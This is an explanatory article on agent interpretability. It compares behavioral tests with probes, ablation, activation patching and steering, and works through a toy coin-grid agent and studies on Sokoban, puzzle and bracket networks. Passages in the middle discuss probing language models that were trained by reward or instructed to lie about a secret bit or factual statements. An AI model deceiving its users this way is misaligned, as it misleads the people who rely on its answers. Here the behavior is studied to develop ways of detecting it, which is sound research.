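# When behavioral and internal causal evidence about an agent disagree

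## Two ways to find out what drives an agent

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game or clicks through a website. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent observes and remembers. In most modern agents, a neural network computes this rule, and training sets the network's weights. No programmer specifies which features of the world the agent should respond to, so researchers who want to know why an agent turned left have to find out by experiment.

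Researchers can study an agent from the outside, by changing its environment and watching what it does, or from the inside, by reading and editing the numbers its network computes. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) liken the study of inputs and outputs to behaviorism, which explained conduct by stimulus and response alone, and the study of internals to the cognitive science that displaced it in the 1960s. They regard the two as complementary. Behavioral evidence is limited because two networks with identical behavior can run very different computations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers have more access to a network's internals than neuroscientists have to a brain's. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, they know the network's causal structure down to the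 last parameter and can read every variable in it. It is much harder to establish which of those variables matter and what they stand for, and the internal evidence sometimes conflicts with the behavioral evidence.

### A small agent

An agent might move through a five-by-five grid that contains one coin, going up, down, left or right at each step. Its policy network takes in a description of the grid as a list of numbers, passes them through one or more layers of simple units, and outputs four probabilities that add up to 1, called the action distribution. The units' values are called activations. They change with each new situation, while the weights that connect the units stay the same after training.

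Suppose the coin always lies in the agent's row, so the agent has almost no probability of stepping up or down, and the network has a single layer of three units. Units 1 and 2 each take the value +1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. Both are carriers of the coin's side, meaning parts of the network that hold that variable's value. Unit 3 takes the value +1 for a gold coin and −1 for a silver one. The output stage adds units 1 and 2, gives unit 3 no weight, and converts the sum x into the probability of a step to the right by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This probability is 0.88 when the coin is on the right and the sum is 2, and 0.12 when the coin is on the left and the sum is −2. Trained networks are never this simple, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

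### The methods

An environment counterfactual changes one feature of the agent's situation to see whether its behavior changes. It doesn't require looking inside the network. The researcher moves the coin from the right to the left without changing the grid, the agent's position or the coin's color, and compares the two action distributions. Because only the coin's side changed, any difference in behavior is an effect of the move.

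A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a variable from the network's activations. The researcher runs the agent through many grids, records the activations and the true color of each coin, fits the probe on some of these records and tests it on the rest. If the probe beats a suitable control, such as a probe trained on random labels, the variable is decodable. A probe on the coin agent would predict the color from unit 3 without error.

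Yet color has no influence on where this agent goes. A probe provides internal evidence but not causal evidence, because fitting one changes nothing in the network and shows only that certain activations correlate with a certain variable. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) separates two conditions that people often conflate when they claim that a network represents X. The first, Information, is that the activations carry information about X, which a successful probe establishes. The second, Use, is that the network draws on that information to perform its task, and only an intervention on the activations can test this.

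In real networks, how well a probe can read information from an internal state doesn't always match whether that state affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the image tokens (the network's internal states for patches of the picture) that cover the objects, but swapping those tokens for others no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the object tokens changed the answer even though probes recovered little information about the count.

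The three remaining methods are internal interventions, which edit activations during the network's computation. Ablation removes a part's signal by setting the part to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Neuroscientists similarly study a brain region by looking at what a lesion there disrupts. Zeroing units 1 and 2 makes the coin agent step left or right with equal probability, and zeroing unit 3 changes nothing. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which fits most of these methods into one mathematical framework, notes that an ablation addresses whether a network uses a concept but not how the network uses it.

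Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those it produced on another input. The researcher runs the agent with the coin on the left, stores some of the activations, then runs it again with the coin on the right and overwrites the new values with the stored ones during the run. The patch can cover anything from a single unit to a whole layer. Researchers usually prefer patches to noise or constants because the patched part then takes only values it would have on some input, as *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, explains. The two inputs should differ in a controlled way, because if the coin on the left is also silver and the coin on the right is gold, a patch can carry over both differences at once.

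Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push behavior one way. A common choice is the average activations with the coin on the left minus the average with the coin on the right. For the coin agent, with colors balanced, this difference is −2 for units 1 and 2 and 0 for unit 3. Adding the vector once while the coin is on the right moves units 1 and 2 from +1 to −1, their value when the coin is on the left. Adding it five times moves them to −9, a value that no coin produces.

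### Two quantities to compare

Write f(s) for the agent's action distribution in situation s, and s′ for the same situation with feature X changed. Let D be the distance between two distributions, here half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so that 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The behavioral effect of X is then

B(X) = the average, over situations s, of D(f(s), f(s′)).

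For an internal part Z, write f_Z(s) for the distribution that comes out when the researcher edits Z while the network processes s. The internal effect is

I(Z) = the average, over situations s, of D(f(s), f_Z(s)).

In the coin agent, B(side) is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, and B(color) is 0. Patching only unit 1 with its value from the opposite side makes the sum 0 and the probability 0.5, so I(unit 1) is 0.38. I(unit 3) is 0.

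Both quantities closely resemble published measures. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) defines the average causal effect of an input feature on a network's output, relative to the feature's baseline value. Barez and colleagues define an average intervention effect as the mean change in a performance score when a researcher replaces the activations of some components. Those measures keep the sign of the change, which D discards. Two edits can therefore have the same I even if one sends the agent left and the other sends it up, so it helps to look at the distributions as well as the averages.

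Both numbers depend on which change is tested. Moving the coin from two squares on the right to one square on the right gives a B of exactly 0, because units 1 and 2 register only which side the coin is on. Someone who tested only that change would conclude that the coin's position does not matter.

### When the two kinds of evidence must agree

If every path from a network's input to its output passes through a given layer, the policy can be split at that layer. The first part computes the layer's activations h(s), and the second part is a function g that turns those activations into an action distribution. The whole policy is then f(s) = g(h(s)).

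Now run the agent on s and, at the cut, replace all of h(s) with h(s′). The later part of the network receives h(s′) and has no other source of information about the situation, so it puts out

g(h(s′)) = f(s′),

which is the distribution the agent would have had if the researcher had changed the environment. It follows that D(f(s), g(h(s′))) = D(f(s), f(s′)) in every situation. The averages must then be equal too, and I(whole layer) = B(X). In the coin agent, writing −1, −1 over +1, +1 and leaving the color as it was gives a probability of 0.12, just as moving the coin does.

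Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this result for language models in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They call such a layer a complete cut and the effect of swapping the whole input the total effect. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the result holds exactly for any two inputs that have the same length and line up position by position. The patch must also cover every position in the layer, and each block must take input only from the block before it. Patching only one word's position, the usual practice, is a partial cut because the output can still depend on the other words.

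The same fact is known from mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into an indirect part that runs through an intermediate variable and a direct part that bypasses it. If nothing bypasses the variable, the indirect effect equals the total effect, as *Causal Abstraction* sets out for neural networks. Some networks have this property by design. In the model that *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes, the input reaches the output only through a bottleneck of concept representations, so the direct effect is zero.

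Information stored in memory can bypass a patch, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent sees the coin at the first step, a wall then hides it, and the network keeps the coin's side in a memory state. Patching only the layer that processes the current view would leave that memory unchanged, so the agent would keep walking to the right. The researcher also has to replace the memory with the one the agent would have formed if the coin had been on the left from the start.

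Because the identity holds for any network, it doesn't show how a particular one works. It is useful as a positive control, a test on a case where the answer is known. If a whole-layer patch fails to reproduce the behavioral change, either the code has a bug or some path bypasses the layer. The identity also provides a reference point for measuring smaller edits. Barez and colleagues describe a common score, counterfactual effect recovery, which divides the change produced by a patch by the change produced by swapping the inputs. A whole layer scores 1, while unit 1 of the coin agent scores 0.5. The score becomes unstable when swapping the inputs has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. In practice, it can also rise above 1 or fall below 0.

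### Where disagreement comes from

The derivation depends on four assumptions: the researcher edited the activations instead of only reading them, edited the entire layer, wrote in the values from the changed situation, and measured the same outcome in the same situations. Behavioral and internal evidence can disagree only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

Most often the edit misses some carriers. Patching unit 1 recovers half the effect because unit 2 still holds the old side. Tanyel and Ayvaz show nearly the same thing in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They used two versions of a movie review that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at an early layer moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. The shortfall can be much larger. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers changed a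 prompt, measured the effect on a language model's output, and then patched two groups of positions that an attribution method had identified as important. Together the two groups recovered 16.2 percent of the effect in one model and 19.3 percent in another. A partial edit can have even less effect when any one of several carriers is enough for the behavior (redundancy), or when later parts of the network offset the loss of an earlier one (self-repair).

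An edit can also set values that the network never produces on its own. If a researcher forces unit 1 to −10 while the coin is on the right, the probability of stepping right falls from 0.88 to almost zero. I(unit 1) is then 0.88, more than the 0.76 that moving the coin can produce. Such values may also open a dormant pathway, a route to the output that natural inputs never activate. Patching reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because values that are each natural can form an unnatural combination. With unit 1 patched, the coin agent has one unit at −1 and the other at +1, which no position of the coin produces. Such a combination can change the output by more or less than the total effect. In the language model Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the adjective and verb positions of the reviews and moved the answer by 120.3 percent of the total effect at one layer and 121.7 percent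 at the next. Of the seven models they tried, it was the only one where patching moved the answer by more than 100 percent of the total effect.

Sometimes the two tests measure different things. Zeroing unit 1 lowers the probability of a step to the right from 0.88 to 0.73, but that step remains the most likely action, so a researcher who records only the most likely action finds no effect. The choice of outcome also matters in trained networks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) covers networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Ablating one of their two internal streams barely changed the share of individual output symbols that were correct, but it lowered the rate of valid paths by 32.5 percent.

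Situations can differ as easily as outcomes, especially when an agent acts for many steps. The identity concerns a single decision. Changing one action puts the agent in a different situation, and from then on the two runs differ in far more than feature X. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the original and altered runs picked the same page element in only 28 percent of pairs, and the word overlap between the pages they had reached was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical pages. Swapping activations between such runs at later steps means little. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) extends patching to entire episodes in experiments on robot-control policies. At every time step, the recorded activations of one episode replace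 those of another, in anywhere from one layer to all of them. The activations then come from one history and the robot's surroundings from another. This is a legitimate experiment, but it is no longer the counterpart of changing one feature in one situation.

Finally, the internal claim may rest on a probe alone, in which case there is no I(Z) to compare with B(X). Somebody who reads the color off unit 3 and concludes that the agent cares about color will find that recoloring the coin doesn't change its behavior. These results don't contradict each other, because the probe shows only that color information is present, while recoloring the coin tests whether the agent uses it.

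For any variable, a researcher can ask whether it is decodable, whether changing it in the environment alters behavior, and whether editing the part of the agent thought to carry it alters behavior. If all three answers are the same, there is no conflict. The table lists the other six combinations, with what a researcher would observe in agents that walk toward coins. It leaves out conflicts in which both changes alter behavior but by different amounts.

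| Decodable? | Environment change matters? | Internal edit matters? | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A probe reads the coin's color; recoloring the coin and editing the color unit both leave the agent's moves as they were |
| Yes | Yes | No | A probe reads the coin's side; moving the coin turns the agent around, ablating the part does not |
| Yes | No | Yes | A probe reads the color; recoloring the coin does nothing, steering along the probe's direction turns the agent around |
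| No | Yes | Yes | A probe for the coin's side fails; moving the coin and patching the part both turn the agent around |
| No | Yes | No | A probe for the coin's side fails; moving the coin turns the agent around, patching the part does not |
| No | No | Yes | A probe for the color fails; recoloring the coin does nothing, editing the part turns the agent around |

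## Information that can be read from the network but does not guide its actions

A probe can predict a variable without error from a part of the network that has no influence on the agent's actions, as the coin agent's color unit showed. In a two-unit version of that agent, unit 1 holds the coin's side and unit 2 its color, with the same values as before, and the output stage computes x = 2 × unit 1 + 0 × unit 2. For a gold coin on the right, x is 2 and the probability of a step to the right is 0.88. A probe that answers "gold" whenever unit 2 is positive is correct on every grid. But zeroing unit 2, or setting it to −1 as a silver coin would, leaves x at 2, so I(unit 2) is 0.

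The probe's accuracy depends on how unit 2 varies with the coin's color. The internal effect depends on the weight from unit 2 to the action, which is not used to fit the probe. Higher probe accuracy therefore does not imply a larger internal effect.

This can also happen with a variable that the agent responds to. If the network held a second copy of the coin's side in a unit with zero weight, moving the coin would turn the agent around and a probe would read the side from the copy, but editing the copy would not change what the agent does. The agent would be using the coin's side, but not the copy of it in that unit.

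### Why a network holds information it does not use

Often the information is there because the input contained it. Each layer passes on much of what it receives, and training does little to remove details that do no harm. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to report one digit of a number in another base, then ran the same probes on copies with their initial random weights. Even in these untrained copies, the probes could substantially decode several quantities that a person would compute on the way to the answer, some of them nearly as well as after training. Information can also remain after the network has used it, which may be why probes could still read the count from object tokens in the last layer of the vision models described earlier.

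A probe may instead have found a correlate of the intended variable. In Jayabahu (2026), *The Truth Was Never Gone*, language models play a game in which they should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and its opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on ally rounds could be tracking either. One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned from rewards to answer falsely on every rival round. On those rounds, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006, where 1 is a perfect ranking by the true bit, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse. A probe fitted on both kinds of rounds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score could easily have been mistaken for proof that the model had stopped representing the truth. But the prompt states the bit, so the better probe may only be reading a retained copy of the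 input, and Jayabahu did not test whether the model uses the information that probe reads.

In written reasoning, a probe that appears to read a model's decision may only be reading the word it is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, fitted the same kind of probe to two targets at the same position in a model's text: the candidate answer it was about to mention and its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in a synthetic reasoning task, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6 percent of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 18.6 percent. The final-answer probe reached 85.7 percent one token before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, so someone who tested only there could mistake preparation for the next word for a settled decision.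 With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, and with a different probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention.

Game-playing agents are often trained with actor-critic methods, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the network outputs both action probabilities and a value estimate, which predicts the reward still to come. The training procedure uses this estimate to work out which actions did better than expected, but the agent doesn't use it to choose a move. Because both outputs are computed from the same internal layers, a unit can affect the value estimate without affecting the action. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes that accounted for 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the variance in such an estimate, depending on the layer. They suspect that the probes indirectly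 count the squares the agent will step on, which nearly determines the value. They don't report editing the value signal, so it remains open whether the agent's moves also depend on it.

Finally, the probe may compute the answer itself. Suppose a researcher asks whether the coin is either gold and on the right or silver and on the left. No unit in the example holds the answer, and a linear probe can be right on at most three of the four combinations. A small neural network used as a probe can multiply the values of the two units and be right on all four. It would also be right on new grids, so testing on held-out data does not show that the probe computed the answer. Such testing can show that a probe has memorized its training examples. Han and colleagues fitted four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, to the state of Qwen3.5-4B before it had begun to reason.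 Accuracy on the training examples rose with probe size from 30.0 to 95.9 percent, while accuracy on new examples stayed between 15.7 and 19.3 percent, about chance.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares inside a walled grid. The player cannot pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network of 1.29 million parameters on 10-by-10 levels with four boxes. The network's memory is laid out like the grid, with 64 numbers for every square in each of three layers.

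They fitted linear probes for things a plan might contain. For each square, the box-direction probe predicts which way a box will next move from it, if any will. The agent-direction probe does the same for the agent. Two others predict which box the agent will move next and which target will receive the next box. The probes are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds), scaled from 0 to 100.

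To test whether the network uses these signals, they made the smallest edit to the activations that would change the probe's output. A linear probe scores an option such as "up" by multiplying the activations h by its weights p and adding the products, written h · p. The aim is to lift this score to a chosen level α while moving h as little as possible. The shortest route runs along p itself. Adding t copies of p raises the score by t‖p‖², where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so the edited activations are

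h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖².

If p = (3, 4) and h = (−1, 2), the score is 5 and ‖p‖² is 25, so reaching α = 30 requires adding exactly one copy of p to h. That gives h′ = (2, 6), whose score is 6 + 24 = 30. If the score already exceeds α, the edit changes nothing. For the direction probes, the researchers also set the scores of the competing options to 0.

The average causal effect is the share of cases in which the edit changed the agent's behavior accordingly.

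| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 poorly predicts a probe's causal effect. The next-box probe is slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe but has a smaller effect. The box-direction probe scores 14 points higher in F1 than the agent-direction probe and has about seven times the effect. A badly chosen edit strength (α) is an unlikely explanation for the small effects, because the researchers searched for the α that worked best for each probe. A very large α made the agent act at random, and a very small one did not change its course.

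Even the box-direction edit fails about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it seems to work only when the new move would not cause a simple deadlock, such as pushing a box against a wall where it gets stuck but can't stay. When an edit fails, the agent may therefore still be using the edited signal but avoiding a bad move. The best-case measure allows for this by trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them takes effect without causing such a deadlock.

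However, an agent is more likely to succeed at least once in three tries than in a single try. If each try succeeded independently 7.1 percent of the time, at least one of three would succeed in 1 − 0.929³ = 19.8 percent of cases, close to the 20.7 percent measured for the agent-direction probe. The same calculation gives 15.6 percent for the next-box probe, against 15.1 measured, and 87.0 percent for the box-direction probe, against 82.5 measured. The best-case column therefore adds little information to the average column, and the 82.5 percent does not by itself confirm the explanation about deadlocks.

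The agent appears to make some use of the agent-direction signal. On a custom level with two equally good paths, editing along that probe's direction on the first step was enough to determine which path the agent took. Where many paths were available, the box-direction edits guided it better, and the researchers conclude that the agent relies on the agent-direction signal as secondary guidance. However, the table has no row for edits in random directions, so some of the 4.6 to 7.1 percent could come from disturbances that happened to produce the requested move.

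### Puzzles, true statements and brackets

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, studied in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, shows a sharper split between the information that can be read from it and the information that guides its actions. This 27-million-parameter network revises two internal states, one high-level and one low-level, over as many as 16 rounds. After the last round, linear probes on the high-level state detected with 87.5 to 88.3 percent accuracy whether a Sudoku cell repeated a digit in its row, column or 3-by-3 box. For mazes, they classified the network's path as valid or invalid with 95.7 percent accuracy.

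The researchers then removed the part of the state z that lay along each probe's direction:

z ← z − (z · w)w,

where w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. This had little effect in either task, about as much as removing a random direction. Zeroing the entire high-level state in every round lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. So the state matters and the measure can register damage, yet the directions that best predicted broken rules mattered no more than random ones.

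A probe's direction can affect a language model's behavior even though most of the features the probe weights heavily do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the 16,384 features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, where chance would give fewer than one.

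Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer between "True" and "False" for 13 percent of the statements, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features.

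The truth probe's direction still affects the model's answers, since removing all of it flipped 18.1 percent of them. The probe-only features also had more effect than random ones, and when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent against 8.5. In a run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent, so the flips did not make the model more honest. These results show that a feature's large weight in the probe is not enough to conclude that the model relies on that feature.

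In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), a task in which they knew every relevant variable. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could decode the depth, which is the number of open brackets, and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. On the harder versions of the task, the predicted depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, but removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy. Blocking the network's attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random position.

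Two further results make it less clear that the network does not use this information. Removing a random set of directions did substantial harm, while removing the same number of distance directions did almost none, so a random edit is not always a harmless baseline. Sharma and colleagues also edited the internal quantities that determine where the network attends, and found that the depth and distance directions did play a part there. They think the attention mechanism likely uses this information. If so, the network uses depth and distance to find the right bracket, and removing them from the place where the probe reads them would not reveal that use.

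### When editing the probe's direction does nothing

The bracket experiment shows that a network may use a variable even if editing the probe's direction has no effect, because the network may read the variable from a different direction. In the example with two units, suppose that unit 2 takes the values +3 and −3, and that in every recorded grid a coin on the right is gold and a coin on the left is silver. Both units now predict the coin's side without error. A probe with a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights, as in the Sokoban experiments, puts all its weight on unit 2 because a smaller weight is enough there. Removing that direction leaves x at 2 and does not change the action. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the coin's side, which is the only thing it responds to.

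The Hierarchical Reasoning Model shows signs of this problem. The researchers fitted each probe with five random seeds and measured the cosine between the resulting directions, which is 1 when they are identical. Probes for whether a maze cell lies near the goal were 84.9 percent accurate, but their directions had an average cosine of 0.06, barely above the 0.035 expected of random directions. The average for dead-end probes was 0.02. Removing a direction that the next fit would not find again reveals very little about the variable. The Sudoku probes agreed better, with a cosine of about 0.71, so the null result there deserves more weight, although about half of one direction's squared length is still perpendicular to the other.

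An edit can also leave contradictory copies of the information in place. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square that currently held the box or the agent, while the rest of the memory still held the old plan. They suggest this may be why the network usually formed a better plan and followed it once the edits stopped. Later layers may also offset the loss through the self-repair mentioned earlier. The result also depends on how the edit is made. Bush and colleagues, who studied the same kind of network on simple handmade levels in 2025, just added the probe's vector to the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues report that on hard levels they needed a more precise edit to see any causal effect, so the cruder edit would have made the box-direction signal look unused.

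Sometimes a measure of behavior stays at zero because it is too coarse to detect a change. In the truth-probe experiment, removing 16 shared features flipped no answers in two of the twelve categories of statements. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model preferred one answer so strongly in those categories that a small edit could not reverse the preference. Weakening the preference would still be an effect, but a count of flipped answers does not include it.

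The edit may also fail to work, which a positive control can reveal. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether the answer signal found by their probe controlled what Qwen3.5-4B wrote. They steered the activations in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. As a positive control, they first steered at the position where the model gives its answer, because a working edit should be able to change the answer there. It changed 0 of 400 answers. Following a rule set in advance, they declared the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the signal.

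Steering elsewhere changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the code was able to affect the model's output. A different intervention at the same layer had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced the whole state before one candidate's name with the state before another's, the model mentioned the other candidate next in 70.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, but this follow-up was exploratory and had no positive control for final answers. It is also unsurprising that the full state just before a word controls that word.

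Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether a language model, Gemma 3 4B, distinguishes gains and losses that are still open from those already settled, a difference that affects how much risk people take. They could decode the distinction from the network, but steering along its direction produced a median change of zero in the model's wagers and risk ratings. They conclude that the direction doesn't reliably control risk-taking. They also steered the model while it labeled each situation as open or settled, using a slightly different direction, and the share of "settled" labels rose only from 14.0 to 19.8 percent. If steering barely changes how the model labels the situations, the lack of a median change in wagers is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the distinction. A median of zero can also hide changes in nearly half of the answers.

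### Controls for probes and for edits

The standard safeguard for a probe is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict meaningless labels and compares the scores. If the probe does almost as well on the meaningless labels, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. A large gap makes it more credible that the activations contain the variable, but it is not evidence that the network uses it. The color probe in the two-unit agent would pass easily, even though the agent doesn't use color to act. Probes also need positive controls. Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the activations and checked that their probe could find it. The probe was right 97.5 percent of the time when the signal was at full strength and 31.7 percent of the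 time at a tenth of that strength.

An edit to a network also needs a random edit as a control, because removing anything can do damage. In a version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model trained with a different gradient method, removing the 50 most active sparse-autoencoder features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 29.64 percentage points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 29.63. The drop therefore doesn't show that the most active features mattered more than others.

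A good random control also matches the size of the edit. A probe direction and a random direction are each one dimension, but removing them can change the activations by very different amounts. A norm-matched control moves the activations in a random direction by the same distance as the original edit. In the state-swapping experiment by Han and colleagues, noise of matched size left the next mention unchanged in 99.0 percent of cases, so the size of the swap could not explain its effect. A larger edit can also have a smaller effect. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the truth probe flipped fewer answers than removing the shared features, although the probe-aligned features made up 13.9 percent of the activations' length and the shared features only 5.7 percent.

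A researcher should also check that the edit made the intended change and no others. This is especially important in amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021 to test whether a network uses a property present in its activations. The researcher removes the property from the activations and looks for a change in behavior. One common way to remove it is to train a linear classifier for the property, delete the direction the classifier uses, train another classifier on what is left, and repeat. Tiwari and colleagues summarize the original finding as showing that how well a probe detects a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it.

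In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well such edits work. They edited the activations of the language model BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys [...] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". After each edit, they used separately trained validation probes to read the activations. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property, here the number (singular or plural) of the subject. Selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang use in a different sense, measures how well the edit preserved another property, here the number of the other noun.

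When an edit replaces "singular" with "plural", completeness is 1 − D, where D is the distance between the validation probe's output and full certainty of "plural". When an edit removes a property with k possible values, D is the distance between the probe's output and an even split across those values, and completeness is 1 − D × k/(k − 1). Suppose that after an attempt to remove grammatical number, the probe still gives one of the two values a probability of 0.83. Its distance from an even split is 0.33, so completeness is 1 − 0.33 × 2 = 0.34.

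The two removal methods scored about that badly in BERT's last layer, with completeness of 0.33 and 0.30, though their selectivity was 0.78. A method that replaces the value, using the same classifiers as one of the removal methods, reached a completeness of 1.00 with a selectivity of 0.72, and had a much more consistent effect on BERT's choice of verb. A removal method, such as the ablations in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the bracket transformers, may therefore give a null result only because much of the property survived. However, no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so removal creates activations that were absent from the validation probes' training data. Canby and colleagues think this may be why removal scores so poorly.

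### A null result with a working control

A probe can show whether information is present in a network, but finding out whether the network uses it requires a validated intervention. Null results are most convincing if the same edit, in the same place, has a large effect when it carries a different variable. Darade and Thorat obtained such a result with their base-conversion task. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to report the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The textbook method is to divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing the result by B.

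Probes suggested that the network did the same. A linear probe at the position where the network receives D accounted for 96 percent of the variance in the rounded quotient. A linear formula applied to N, B and D accounted for only 50 percent, so the network had made the quotient easier to read than it was in the input. If the output positions took the quotient from that position, replacing the signal they received from it with the one from another problem should change the answer whenever the two quotients differed.

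Darade and Thorat patched that connection at every layer. When the other problem differed only in N or only in B, the network gave its original answer every time. When the other problem differed only in D, the network switched to that problem's answer in 99.84 percent of cases. The D result is the positive control. It shows that the patch worked, the connection matters and the measure could detect a change, so the method is unlikely to explain why N and B did not transfer. The output positions receive D, not the quotient, along this connection, even though a probe can read the quotient where the connection begins.

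This result covers only one connection, and the network could in principle compute the quotient elsewhere and pass it on from there. Darade and Thorat therefore searched for a small set of attention connections that would be enough to solve most problems. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, the networks still answered 93.4 percent of new problems correctly. In these reduced networks, N, B and D traveled along mostly separate paths and came together only at the output positions.

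## Skill without a readable variable, and a readable variable without skill

Researchers often compare a probe's results with the agent's score on its task, without editing anything inside the network. An agent may play well although no probe finds the variable that the task seems to require, or play badly although a probe reads the variable easily. The first result is puzzling only if the task does require the variable, and the second only if having the variable is enough to play well. Both assumptions are hard to check in most environments, because nobody knows exactly what the agent has to keep track of or how well it could have done.

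### Steering a hidden automaton

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, avoided this difficulty by building tasks from finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, and each symbol it receives can move it from one to another. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability p, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether the current choice is its own, and how many steps remain, but never the state. The reward is 1 if the final state is accepting (for parity, an even count) and 0 otherwise.

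Because the automaton is known, Allchin could work out the best possible play backward from the end. Let V(q, r) be the probability of success from state q with r steps left if the agent plays perfectly. With no steps left, V is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. For earlier steps,

V(q, r) = p × max V(q′, r − 1) + (1 − p) × mean V(q′, r − 1),

where q′ is the state that a symbol leads to, and the maximum and the mean run over all symbols. Take parity with p = 0.5. With one step left, the agent is sure to succeed if it controls that step and succeeds half the time if it doesn't, so V is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from either state. With two steps left, both possible next states are worth 0.75, so V is 0.75 again, and so on for any length. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 of the best possible rate. Allchin reports rewards as fractions of this kind. On the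 raw scale, a success rate of 0.75 on parity would look mediocre although no agent could do better.

Allchin then fits a linear probe for the state. The probe gap is its accuracy on new episodes minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A capacity test trains the same kind of network to predict the state directly, with the correct answers supplied. The recurrent network used in most of the experiments, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), reached an accuracy of 1.00 in this test, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. If an agent with this network learns from reward and ends up without a readable state, the cause is not a lack of capacity in the architecture.

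### Two ways to play badly

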